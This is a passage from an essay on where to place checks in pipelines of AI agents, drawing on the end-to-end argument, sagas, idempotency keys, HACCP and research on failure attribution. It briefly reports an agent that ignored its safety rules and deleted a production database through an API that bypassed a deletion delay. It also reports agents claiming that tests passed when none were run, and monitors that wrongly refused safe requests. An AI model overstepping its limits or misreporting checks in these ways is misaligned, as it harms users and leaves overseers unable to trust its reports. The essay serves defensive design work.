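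Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows in which an agent would do something harmful. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. In one workflow, a cleanup command stayed inside a folder the agent was allowed to change, so a defence that checked only the location could have let it through. Cordon's list of pending deletions showed that the command would remove more files than the policy allowed. Because the researchers designed both the system and the workflows, the perfect score is weak evidence about risks they did not think of.

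*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compared holding effects back with other remedies. In the test, a workflow was about to send an email when something made the email invalid, such as a failed tool or a timeout. The test included 100 trials for each of five such causes.

| How the system handled the email | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Send it, then compensate after a failure | 400 |
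| Return to a saved state and try again | 200 |
| Hold it until commit (Atomix) | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong category | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid emails in a parallel test, so Atomix did not score zero by blocking everything. Two other methods that held the email back also scored zero. The last row shows how much the result depends on someone correctly labelling the email as irreversible.

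Atomix had less of an advantage in ordinary recovery. When the researchers made 30 percent of tool calls fail in a set of customer service tasks, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, while returning to a saved state completed 16. Most of the other methods completed almost none.

Even though Atomix holds effects back, it has to release two irreversible effects one after the other, and the second may fail after the first has happened. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no system of this kind can prevent that unless the outside services support a commit protocol. Atomix also doesn't check whether an action is right, but a designer can attach such a check before the commit.

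In the file transfer, B reads the copy back from the disk, so the check covers the actual result. The shop, however, can't inspect a payment that hasn't happened yet, so it can only check the instruction to pay. The payment service may still make a mistake afterwards.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API. Abdelwahab says the aim is to keep the point of no return far from a single click. The delay also holds the effect back, but the deletion goes ahead by default, so only customers who notice in time are protected. An outbox like Cordon's releases nothing until a check has passed.

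### Making repetition harmless

Sometimes the payment has to happen before the end check. For example, the fifth agent may need a confirmation number for its email, and the payment service issues one only after paying. Suppose the service sends the $120 but its reply gets lost. The third agent can't tell whether the refund went through, and if it tries again, the customer may receive $240.

A request identifier, often called an idempotency key, prevents this. The shop creates and saves one before the first attempt at a refund, then sends it with every attempt at that refund. The payment service stores the identifier with the outcome. If the identifier arrives again, the service returns the stored outcome instead of processing the refund again.

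The service has to record the payment and the identifier in a single step, or a crash between the two could still cause a double payment. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a related flaw in a draft protocol that updated the amount spent before it returned a response. If the response was lost, a retry without a stable record could count the spending twice. In another protocol, the web interface required an identifier, but the version for agents' tools left it optional. A formal model showed that repeating a request without an identifier could repeat the payment and the order. The proposed fix makes the identifier mandatory and ties it to the content of the request.

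Each refund also needs its own identifier, which must stay the same across repeated attempts. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers $500, returns to an earlier saved state and writes a new reference number for the same transfer, so the bank accepts it as a new transfer. But using only "order 81" as the identifier would block a legitimate second refund for another item in the order. As with duplicate messages in a network, only the application has the information needed to identify repeated requests.

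Identifiers repair only half of premise 4, because they make it safe to repeat a request but don't correct a wrong first attempt. If the first refund went to the buyer of order 18, resending the request with the same identifier returns the record of that payment. To pay the right customer, the shop needs a new identifier and another $120.

### Undoing by compensation

The shop could also try to get the money back. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, developed this approach for databases, where long transactions held on to resources and delayed shorter ones. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect immediately. Each step that may need undoing has a compensating transaction, *C*ᵢ, which makes amends for *T*ᵢ. The database guarantees that one of two things happens. Either the whole sequence completes, or it stops after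 some step *j* and the database runs the compensations in reverse order:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

To compensate for the mistaken refund, the shop would send a correction by email, reverse the entry in its accounts and reclaim $120 from the buyer of order 18. The entry is easy to reverse, but the buyer may have closed their account or may refuse to pay, and the correction can't make anyone forget the first email. Other people can also act on each step as soon as it takes effect. Restoring PocketOS's database was a successful compensation, but it came too late for the customers waiting to collect their cars.

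Agents make compensation harder because somebody has to work out which action undoes which. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to planning by several agents. It keeps each step's inputs and outputs and orders the compensations using a graph of the dependencies between steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating operation and its inputs, and the model may get these wrong. In the refund example, the model might charge the customer of order 81, who hasn't received anything yet. Compensation is therefore another effect that needs a check. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, would require separate authorization for it.

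*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and state over time, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

### Checking before the action

If an effect can't wait for the end check and nobody can undo it, the only option left is to check the action just before it happens. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying actions in advance as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable, and requiring explicit authorization for non-compensable ones. Before the refund, a program could confirm that the customer who complained placed the order, that the amount doesn't exceed the price and that the shop hasn't already refunded the order. A person could approve unusually large refunds.

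Checking a payment partway through the process and then releasing it is weaker than holding it until the end, because the later stages haven't run yet. If one of them reveals that the parcel the customer returned was empty, the money has already gone. The early check also has to rely on a prediction of what the action will do. *POLAR* (2026), for example, checks an agent's planned tool calls against a description of the current state, but doesn't simulate the complete state that would follow.

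The check has to be somewhere the agent can't bypass it. PocketOS's agent didn't follow the explicit safety rules it had been given, and because it used Railway's API, the delay in Railway's dashboard didn't apply.

### Whether each irreversible effect is an end

Irreversible effects refute part of the end-to-end argument. In the refund calculation, the check before payment was more than an optimization, and an end check with retries was not enough to protect the shop. But the end check is still necessary, because premises 1 and 2 don't depend on whether failed attempts are harmful. A shop that checks every payment still needs to know whether it handled the whole refund correctly.

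One could reply that the payment service is also an end of the pipeline, because it accepts the third agent's instruction and acts on it. The check before payment would then be the payment's own end check, which the end-to-end argument justifies. The 1984 paper gives this reply some support, since its discussion of delivery receipts treats the application that carries out a request as an end.

This reading explains why the same check can matter more in one place than another. Confirming the order number before an agent drafts an email only saves work, because another agent can correct the draft, but the same confirmation is essential before a payment. It also implies that the check needs the three marks of an end: the original request, the actual instruction and the power to stop that instruction.

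Treating an irreversible effect as an end risks saving the argument by redefinition. If a designer can call any place where a check turns out to be useful an "end", nothing could count against the argument. The designer therefore has to be able to identify the ends without first asking where checks are needed. Reversibility mostly allows this, because whether a payment service can take money back is a fact about the service. But reversibility is a matter of degree. A hotel may refund a booking minus a fee, and Railway's customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours, so someone still has to decide how much unrecoverable loss makes an effect an end.

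Even then, the reading preserves the argument's advice about where to put checks, but not its guarantee. In the file transfer, a good check leads to a correct result because a failed transfer can be retried. If the check before a payment passes a wrong instruction, a retry won't recover the money. The advice also becomes less distinctive, since a pipeline with an irreversible action at every stage would need a check at nearly every handoff.

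Separate checks on each effect also cannot replace a check of the whole. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car. The hotel and the car may be exactly what the traveller asked for, and so pass separate checks, but they are useless if the flight booking fails. Preventing the loss requires checking all three bookings together before any of them becomes final.

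## Requirements that the final result does not show

A traveller who sees her flight, hotel and car bookings together can tell whether they fit, but not whether an agent showed her passport to a company that had no legitimate reason to see it. The bookings would look the same either way, so checking them more carefully or earlier wouldn't help.

Saltzer accepted that the end-to-end argument has a limit here. Blumenthal and Clark paraphrase his view in *Rethinking the design of the Internet* (2001), citing a personal communication from 1998. They write that the argument was always about requirements that the end points could meet correctly, and that if only something inside the network can meet a requirement, "an end to end argument isn't appropriate in the first place".

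This exception fits the original claim, which was about functions that need the application's knowledge and help. Before applying the argument, a designer therefore has to ask whether an end could meet the requirement at all. Blumenthal and Clark add that an end may be able to help but unwilling. Functions hostile to an application generally have to be in the network, because nobody can expect the application to include them voluntarily. For example, the police can't make a suspect use software that lets them listen in.

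### Confidentiality along the way

Saltzer and colleagues generally wanted applications to do their own encryption. If the network does it, the application has to trust the network with the keys, and the data is readable between the network and the receiving program.

A designer can't rely on a program to encrypt secrets that it may be leaking, so Saltzer and colleagues left that case to network-wide encryption. This encryption can be crude, with one key for all the computers, as long as the key changes often. It prevents someone tapping the line from reading the traffic, but it would not stop a leak to another computer that has the key.

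Moors describes a military version of the same arrangement. Armed forces want the performance of ordinary commercial computers but can't be sure that these computers will keep secrets. Encrypting the data on each link lets them use the computers without first proving them trustworthy.

If a program copies a file from A to B and also sends it to a stranger, the copy on B still matches the checksum. Similarly, suppose an applicant provides her bank statements for the landlord's report, and one of the agents pastes them into an outside translation service. The report may still be completely accurate, and neither she nor the landlord could learn about the leak by reading it. To prevent the leak, the system must block the statements from leaving, using a barrier that the agent cannot switch off.

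### Congestion

A network becomes congested when computers send it more traffic than it can carry. The person who receives a file can't tell from it whether the sender used more than a fair share of the network. The requirement to share the network fairly mostly protects other users, whose traffic can be delayed or lost when a sender takes too much.

On the Internet, the ends do most of the work of controlling congestion. TCP starts a transfer slowly, estimates from the returning acknowledgements how fast it can send, and slows down when packets go missing. Moors argues that this is the wrong place for the function, for several reasons:

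- An end point can't detect that congestion is coming. It can only infer from lost packets that congestion may be present, and on a wireless link the cause may just be noise.
- Each end point has to learn the state of the network separately, which makes it too cautious. The network knows when and where the traffic needs to adapt.
- A sender that slows down sacrifices its own performance to help others. Moors considers it naive to expect this on a commercial Internet.
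- Many end points share the network, so it is the network's responsibility to stop one of them from crowding out the rest.

Moors himself reports that the ends mostly do control congestion, so these reasons don't prove that they can't. But this control depends on cooperation, which probably lasts because most programs use whatever version of TCP came with the computer. A program that doesn't cooperate may get a perfect copy of its file sooner, so checking the file wouldn't show that it hadn't cooperated.

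Agents can cause the same problem. If a hundred research agents query a small library's catalogue, each may return a correct answer, but together they may make the catalogue unusable for everyone else. The total load can be measured only at the library's server.

### Defects too rare to sample

Some requirements do concern the finished product, but nobody can inspect enough of it to confirm that they are met. Testing food for bacteria usually destroys the portion tested, so a factory can test only a sample.

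Suppose 1 unit in 1,000 is contaminated and the laboratory test never makes a mistake. A sample of 60 units contains at least one contaminated unit with probability

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 5.8%.

If a factory tests 60 units from a batch of 10,000 that contains ten contaminated ones, the batch will pass about 94 percent of the time, and all ten will go on sale. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the contamination, the factory would need to test about 3,000 units. Finding no contamination in 60 units is good evidence only that fewer than about 1 in 20 units in the batch are contaminated.

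Retries don't help the factory either. A file transfer that fails its check can replace the bad copy with a good one, but if the factory replaces a failed batch with another made the same way, the new batch will be just as contaminated and will probably pass.

The American food company Pillsbury ran into this problem in the 1960s, when it worked with NASA and the US Army's Natick laboratories on food for astronauts. Testing enough of the finished food to give the assurance they wanted would have used up a large part of each batch. Pillsbury instead developed an approach that became known as hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), which food regulators in many countries later adopted.

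A producer who uses HACCP first identifies the possible hazards and the steps where control is essential. In a dairy, harmful bacteria are a hazard and pasteurisation is a critical control point. The producer sets a limit for that step, such as heating the milk to at least 72 °C for 15 seconds, and monitors the step throughout production. The plan also states what happens to milk that does not meet the limit. The producer keeps records and periodically verifies that the plan works.

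This avoids the sampling problem because a thermometer can monitor the heating of all the milk, whereas a laboratory can count bacteria only in the samples it takes. Checking the heating therefore protects customers from contamination that a test of the finished milk would almost certainly miss. Milk can still become contaminated after it has been heated, so producers also test some finished products, mainly to find out whether the plan is working.

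Rare errors in an agent's work are often easier to deal with, because checking the work usually doesn't destroy it. Suppose agents write 10,000 letters to a company's customers, and 1 in 1,000 includes another customer's account number. Someone who reads 60 letters will probably see nothing wrong, but a program can compare every account number with the customer's record before any letter goes out. Rare errors are a problem for an end check only when inspecting everything would destroy the product or take too much work.

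### Finding the fault

An end check that rejects a result shows that something went wrong, but not where. The location of the fault hardly matters to someone who wants a single file, if a retry works, but it matters a great deal to whoever has to repair the system. Moors points out that end-to-end checks often can't identify the component that needs replacing, while local checks can.

In a pipeline of agents, the faulty step can be hard to find even with a complete log. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table. At step 16, another agent compared the rankings but left the tenth film, *Demon Slayer*, out of one top ten. At step 19, the system answered five instead of six. Someone who knows the right answer can see that five is wrong, but can't tell from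 the answer alone whether the search, the reading or the counting failed.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When dataset to test whether language models could find such faults. It contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems of agents. Three experts labelled each log with the "decisive error" and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took about 84 hours, nearly half an hour per log, and each expert was initially unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

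Models that read the whole log at once identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time. Models that read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake they found identified the right step 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for picking a step at random, averaged the same way. The abstract gives both the 53.5 and 14.2 percent figures for "the best method", but they are averages for two different methods.

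The totals were more useful than the individual diagnoses. In the one hand-designed system, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know which agent to improve first.

Later methods do much better by tracing how information moved between steps. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, EMFA, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. EMFA starts at the step where the failure became visible and works backwards through the information that each step used. It also looks separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and a model judges which one, if corrected, would have saved the run. The table shows how often several methods found the right step without access to the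 task's correct answer. CHIEF is the previous best method in the EMFA comparison.

| Method | Hand-crafted system (58 logs) | Automatically generated systems (126 logs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Reading one step at a time | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| CHIEF | 29.3% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 32.8% | 50.0% |

Deng and colleagues report that with tracing, GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, found the right step in 52.7 percent of runs across the two sets of logs and named the right agent in 72.3 percent. Most of the improvement seems to come from the tracing rather than the model, because the same model found the right step in only 17.9 percent of runs when it just read the whole log.

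In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) trace the records of handoffs back from the final result. They claim higher accuracy than any of the ten other methods they ran, at a much lower cost. But they supplied the correct answers for Who&When, and the ten did not include EMFA or DeFA, so it isn't clear which method is best. On the published figures, the best methods find the exact step in about half of failed runs.

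Even the correct labels are somewhat uncertain, because they depend on the experts' judgment of what would have happened after a correction. The step to correct may also differ from the step where the trouble began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats identifying these two steps as separate questions and predicts that the answers will differ in some runs.

A newer dataset, Who&When Pro, does not rely on this judgment. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers took successful runs, injected one error into each, and kept only those that then failed, which gave them 12,326 runs with a known cause. Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3 percent of a sample of 300.

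That improvement may be smaller than it looks, because injected errors can be unusually easy to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined two of the agent systems in this dataset. A simple classifier that scored each step's written reasoning separately found the faulty step in 95 to 100 percent of runs. In one of the systems, the injection had also removed all reasoning after the error. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100 percent, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

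Xu and Gao's result makes the 80.3 percent score weaker evidence that a method could find faults that arise naturally. It doesn't show that the score is spurious, because models without this training lost at most 9 points.

*VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving the software around agents, found that only 35.7 percent of injected faults made a successful run fail, so a mistake in a log is not necessarily the reason for the failure. Reading the logs also identified the kind of fault much more reliably than its location. VERSE therefore gives its optimizer tools to run code and test a diagnosis, instead of relying on the log alone.

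### Sending a record to the end

A defender of the end-to-end argument could reply that if the result doesn't show how the pipeline produced it, the pipeline can also deliver a record of the process, and the end can check both. The dairy can send its temperature records with the milk, and the agents can send their log with the report.

This keeps the final judgment at the endpoint, but the endpoint now depends on whoever made the record. Blumenthal and Clark discuss a similar problem with labels that describe a message's contents, since it may be hard to force people to label messages accurately. They suggest that the authorities could subscribe to a service and check its labels, and that occasional checks may secure reasonable compliance if the penalties are large enough.

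Such checks work by deterrence. If a dairy falsifies 1 temperature record in 1,000, an inspector who examines 60 records has the same 5.8 percent chance of finding a false one as the laboratory had of finding a contaminated unit. The dairy may still be honest because it fears the penalty. But a penalty can't prevent a thermometer from occasionally giving a wrong reading, so the dairy also has to test its thermometers.

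The alternative is to have someone independent make or certify the record. Blumenthal and Clark describe trusted third parties who sign and date messages, or examine a transaction as a notary would. They warn that this tends to become less reliable as the time between the third party's involvement and the transaction grows. For example, a web page may change after someone has rated it. The recipient also has to decide whether to trust the third party, because a signed record can still be false, as can a signed message between agents.

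How well a record works therefore depends on the requirement:

- It works best for locating an honest mistake, because the agent that made it has no reason to hide it. The log should come from the software that runs the agents' tools, since an agent's own account of what it did may be wrong.
- It works for pasteurisation if the instrument is accurate and the record covers all the milk.
- It works poorly for confidentiality, because the record has to show that something did not happen. It can do that only if every route out of the system passes through the recorder. Even then, the end learns about a leak after the secret has gone.
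- For congestion, a sender's record covers only the sender's own traffic. Someone would have to combine it with everyone else's to see whether the network was overloaded.

When the final result does not show whether a requirement was met, a recorder in the middle is necessary for correctness, because without its record the end has nothing to check. The record must also cover the place where the fault occurs. Even a complete and accurate log of the checksum tests at the faulty M.I.T. gateway, sent with every file, would have shown that every packet passed.

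## Why a check by one stage does not count for the next

Few handoffs include a complete log. An agent may report only that its part of the job is done and verified, and the next agent has to decide how far to rely on that report. Even if every agent checks its own part, the pipeline can still deliver a result that nobody has compared with the request.

Suppose one agent in the landlord's pipeline finds a court record of an eviction under the applicant's name, a second writes the report, and a third reviews it. The record is about another woman with the same name. The mistake could get through in several ways:

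- Every check is too narrow. The first agent confirms that the names match, the writer confirms that each quotation appears in the record, and the reviewer confirms that the report follows the landlord's template. All of these checks correctly pass.
- The reviewer assumes that the first agent compared the dates of birth, and the first agent assumes that the reviewer will.
- The first agent notes that it has not confirmed the date of birth, but the writer leaves the note out.

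The landlord receives the same wrong report each time, but each problem needs a different fix. A more careful reviewer might solve the second problem but not necessarily the third, because the reviewer never sees the note.

### Checks that are too narrow

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected traces, the full records of runs, from seven systems in which several agents work together. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents playing its staff. The researchers chose tasks that represented what each system was meant to do, often from benchmarks on which its developers had reported results. The traces that people read averaged more than 15,000 lines of text.

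To build the list of failures, expert annotators read about 150 traces from five of the systems and wrote down each kind of failure until they found no new kinds. Three annotators then tested the categories by independently labelling five traces. Their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They rewrote the definitions and tried again on other traces, and after three rounds agreement reached 0.88. A language model then applied the 14 final categories to more than 1,600 traces, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

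Three of the categories concern verification, and they make up 23.5 percent of the failures in the latest revision of the paper. Runs that stopped too early account for 6.2 percent, missing or incomplete verification for 8.2 percent, and incorrect verification for 9.1 percent. The April 2025 revision gives 21.3 percent in one diagram and 31.4 percent in another, so the exact share doesn't mean much. The verification share also leaves out some relevant failures, such as one agent withholding information from another, which Cemri and colleagues count as a coordination failure.

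One of ChatDev's products was a chess program that compiled but broke the rules of chess. Compiling translates a program into a form the computer can run, and it succeeds if the text obeys the rules of the programming language. ChatDev's simulated company has a quality assurance phase, so the pipeline had a place for checking. But compiling requires only the program, while testing the game also requires the request and some knowledge of chess. A stage that receives only the program will naturally check whether it compiles.

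Cemri and colleagues added a check against the task's objective to ChatDev. On 32 programming tasks, the success rate rose from 25.0 to 40.6 percent, or from 8 correct programs to 13. The "15.6%" improvement in the paper is in percentage points. With so few tasks, luck could account for much of the difference. Even with the check, 19 of the 32 programs were wrong.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. In the main text, the researchers describe a step that verifies the high-level objective. In an appendix, they describe a loop that continues until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirms the reviews. The loop gives the agents more chances to revise the program, which might help even if the check itself were no better than before.

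The experiment is encouraging, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much a check against the objective helps. The failure rates are also dated, since many of the runs used models such as GPT-4o. The problem with the chess program doesn't depend on the model, though, because a compiler doesn't check whether a program follows the rules of chess.

### Bad checks in failed runs

Even if incorrect verification were far more common in failed runs than in successful ones, that would be only weak evidence that it caused the failures. Cemri and colleagues found verification faults in successful runs too, so a bad check evidently doesn't always ruin the result.

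Part of the difference could come from the labelling. If a run ends with a wrong answer that an agent approved, a reader who knows the answer is wrong can easily see that the approval was a mistake. Careless approval of a right answer is much harder to notice. So a check that approves everything would look like a fault mainly in the runs that failed, even though it is equally bad in every run.

An earlier mistake could also cause both the wrong answer and the bad check. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents diagnosing faults in large computer systems tended to keep their early wrong beliefs even when contrary evidence emerged. In one experiment, changing only the order of the investigation, so that it led from the symptoms towards the root cause, improved the agents' rate of success in the majority of runs by 14 to 70 percent, depending on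 the model. An agent that starts in the wrong place may therefore reach a wrong diagnosis and then confirm it for the same reason. A stricter final check might not help if the agent still interprets the evidence in light of its first guess.

Task difficulty is another possible common cause, since an incident that is hard to diagnose may also be hard to check. Researchers could control for this by comparing failed and successful runs on the same incident. Many incidents would have both kinds of run, because the agents are inconsistent. Jha and colleagues report that the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded at least once on 89 percent of incidents, but in most runs on only 74 percent.

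Showing that the check made the difference requires changing only the check and running the same tasks again. The ChatDev experiment comes closer to this than a comparison of failed and successful runs does, but the loop may have changed the amount of revision as well as the check.

### Checks that nobody made

An agent can also rely on a check that never happened. Cemri and colleagues describe a trace in which a planning agent took example output as evidence that the tests had passed. A stage that acts on such a belief has no reason to run the tests itself.

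*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports a similar failure in forecasting. It compares five ways of organising agents on 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. On one question, the later stages of a sequential pipeline "did not verify that upstream evidence was substantive before committing a confident probability", and treated the arrival of a message from the previous stage as if it were evidence.

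This kind of confidence measurably worsens forecasts. The Brier score, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the evidence gives no reason to favour either outcome, and each is in fact equally likely. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half, for an average of 0.41. The last stage would have done better to report that it had no evidence, or at least to stay near 50 percent.

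All five arrangements used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, with the same tools and prompt template, so a weaker model at the end of the chain can't explain the failure. Web search was off, which limited what a later stage could look up, but that stage could still have detected that its input contained little evidence and made a less confident forecast. This is a single case, and the differences between pairs of arrangements were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it shows that the failure can happen but not that sequential pipelines are especially prone to it.

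An earlier stage can also assume that a later one will do the checking. A coding agent may submit a patch without testing it because a testing agent comes next. If the testing agent then runs only the tests that the coding agent recommended, each has left the hard part of the work to the other, even though both may be following their instructions.

Adding a second checker can make a pipeline less reliable if each checker relies on the other and becomes less careful. Suppose, for illustration, that a checker working alone catches 90 percent of errors, so 10 percent get through. If two checkers are equally careful and miss errors independently, only 1 percent get through. But if each relies on the other and catches only half of the errors, 25 percent get through. Each must catch more than about 68 percent for the pair to do better than the single checker. The danger is greatest where an agent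 decides for itself how thoroughly to check, whereas software that always runs the same tests would not become less careful.

### Claims that lose their qualifications

In the remaining case, a stage reports that a claim is unverified, but the warning is lost before it reaches a later stage. *Silence Is Endorsement* found that ordinary summarizing can remove such warnings and make later approval more likely. The lemma library in the *VIVA LA VIDA* experiment also lost warnings.

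A summary has to leave things out, and qualifications are easy to cut because the sentence still makes sense without them. The agent writing the summary may also not know what will matter later. Jha and colleagues describe this problem in their diagnostic agents. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the agents have to condense their findings before they know which ones are significant.

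People also drop qualifications when they cite results. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov begin their paper by stating that multi-agent systems "fail in production at rates between 41% and 87%", citing Cemri and colleagues. Those rates come from benchmark tests, and Cemri and colleagues warn that the systems are not directly comparable because they ran on different benchmarks. A reader of the later paper would reasonably think that somebody had measured failures in deployed systems. The numbers match the original apart from some rounding, so comparing them would not reveal the problem unless the reader also checked what they measured.

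Nechepurenko and Shuvalov offer a partial explanation for verification gaps between agents. Conventional software can require a message to have certain fields and reject it if any are missing. Agents mostly exchange prose, and the receiver can't count on it to have the expected form. If a message contains no warning, the receiver can't tell whether there was nothing to warn about or an earlier stage deleted the warning.

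### What a "verified" label would have to carry

A label that reads only "verified" has the same defect, because the check could have been thorough, narrow or assumed. To be useful to the next stage, the label has to include who did the check, what they tested and what they tested it against.

In the landlord's pipeline, for example, the writer might state on the label that every quotation matches the court record and that nobody has compared the dates of birth. The second statement is probably more useful, because it gives the reviewer something specific to do.

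The label also has to apply to the exact text that the stage checked. One way to ensure this is to include a strong checksum of that text in the label. If the next agent computes the checksum of the text it receives and it doesn't match, the text has changed since the check and the label no longer applies. This rule is strict, since even correcting a comma would cancel the label. But a summary of a verified report is a new text that nobody has verified. Moving the report's label to the summary would repeat the M.I.T. gateway's error of putting a fresh checksum on damaged data.

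The need to identify what the checker compared the work with is less obvious. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a simple argument for it in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. Suppose two runs of a system leave the same record, but only one kept to its goal. A monitor that reads only the record must reach the same verdict on both runs, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record would not solve the problem. Only information from outside the record can distinguish the two runs.

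Li and colleagues illustrate this with a citation in a research paper. References to real and invented works can look exactly alike, so a reader has to search the literature to find out whether a cited work exists. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that did not exist.

Under the end-to-end argument, a stage that lacks the necessary information can still make useful guesses, but it cannot be certain. A monitor, for example, might catch many invented references because they look slightly odd. But even a long list of approvals can provide little assurance. The court record fits both women with the applicant's name equally well, so ten agents could read it carefully and approve the report without finding the mistake. To find it, they need the date of birth on the application. If the label names the documents the checker used, the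 reviewer can see that the application was not among them.

The receiver needs to know who or what checked the work, because some checkers are more reliable than others. A program that compares two dates will rarely get the comparison wrong. An agent that reviews its own report may repeat the misreading that caused an error, and another agent running on a similar model may miss the same error. The receiver also needs to know whether the checker examined the work itself or only read another agent's account of it.

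If a claim's verification status were written into the message as a sentence, the next summary could drop or change it. *Silence Is Endorsement* therefore recommends attaching the status to the claim as structured data, so that it does not depend on how an agent words a paragraph. Instructing the final monitor to reject unverified claims was not a reliable substitute, because some models still approved them and others refused legitimate requests. Even when the "unverified" label stayed intact, monitors that heeded it also turned down many safe requests. This is to be expected, because the label indicates that a check is missing but doesn't supply the result, so someone still has to do the check.

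Labels can also go out of date. Jha and colleagues give the example of a database that runs out of memory during a flash sale. The cause is heavier traffic upstream, but the error viewed alone suggests that the problem began in the database. Their system records a belief about each component, and when one belief changes, it notifies the neighbouring components so that the model can reconsider them. A pipeline could similarly withdraw labels when the evidence behind them changes. On average, their system scored seven times as high as ordinary agents on a measure of correct diagnosis across repeated runs. However, it also used a separate program to direct the investigation, so the result doesn't show how much revising beliefs contributed.

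The next stage can sometimes skip a check if the label is detailed enough. If a reliable program has matched every quotation against its source and the text has not changed, the reviewer gains little by matching them again. But the whole result still needs to be checked even when each part has a label, as with the traveller's flight and hotel.

An agent can attach a false label by mistake or on purpose. The proposal for proof-carrying messages, published in October 2026, addresses this by adding evidence to a message for the receiver to check. Suppose the agent asking for the $120 refund attaches proof that the shop's records list order 81 at that price. The second agent no longer has to trust the first agent about the price. But the proof shows only what the records contain, so it would still be valid if the records were wrong or if the customer had asked for a refund on order 18.

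## Deciding which stage of an agent pipeline owns the check

Suppose a finance manager asks a pipeline of five agents for a web page that gives her company's 2025 revenue in euros. The company keeps its accounts in dollars. The first agent, a planner, turns her request into instructions for the others and leaves out "in euros". The plan now reads "Report the company's 2025 revenue on one page." The other agents follow it:

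- The researcher finds the revenue for each quarter and compares the figures with the accounts.
- The analyst adds them up to $48.0 million and repeats the addition.
- The writer drafts the page and confirms that it gives the analyst's total.
- The publisher formats the page, confirms that it displays properly and posts it.

No agent after the planner made a mistake, and every check correctly passed. But at $1.20 to the euro, the manager needed a page that gave €40.0 million. Detailed message labels would not have prevented this, because each agent could truthfully report that it had followed the plan.

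*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions. In chained workflows, the agents adopted the error one after another. The experiments show how an error spreads but not how often a planner makes one, because the researchers planted it.

### Who could have caught the error

The table shows who in the manager's pipeline has the three marks of an end, and adds a reviewing agent that receives the plan and the finished page.

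| Candidate | Has the original request | Sees the finished page | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Yes | No | No |
| Researcher | No | No | No |
| Analyst | No | No | No |
| Writer | No | Only its own draft | Yes, by withholding the draft |
| Publisher | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer with the plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manager | Yes | Only once it is online | No |

Nobody has all three, so this pipeline can't make an end check at all until its designer changes it.

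The reviewer can't tell that anything is wrong, even though it seems like the natural choice to own the check. If a second manager had asked for the 2025 revenue in any currency, the plan and the page would be the same, and the page would be correct. Like the monitors that Li and colleagues describe, the reviewer sees nothing that distinguishes the two cases. It might guess that European readers would prefer euros, but if it stopped every page in dollars, it would also stop the second manager's correct page.

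The designer could repair the pipeline by having the publisher send the finished page back to the planner, but the planner has already misread the request once and may do so again. The designer could instead give the publisher the request word for word. The publisher would then read it afresh, although it might overlook the same two words if it runs on a model similar to the planner's.

The pipeline could also show the page to the manager and wait for her answer. She would notice the dollar sign immediately. She could also choose between the average exchange rate for 2025 and the year-end rate, which her request didn't specify, so even an agent with a perfect copy of the request would have to ask her.

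### When the publisher also sends email

If the page only goes on the website, the manager could check it an hour after publication and have it replaced. A few readers might see the wrong currency, but the harm would probably be small.

Now suppose the publisher also emails the figure to 3,000 customers. Nobody can recall the emails, so the publisher has to hold them until the check passes.

The manager should also see the email in its final form, after the publisher's last edit. If she approves the web page and the publisher then shortens it into an email, the customers receive a text that she hasn't approved. "€40.0 million" could easily become "40 million" when the text is shortened.

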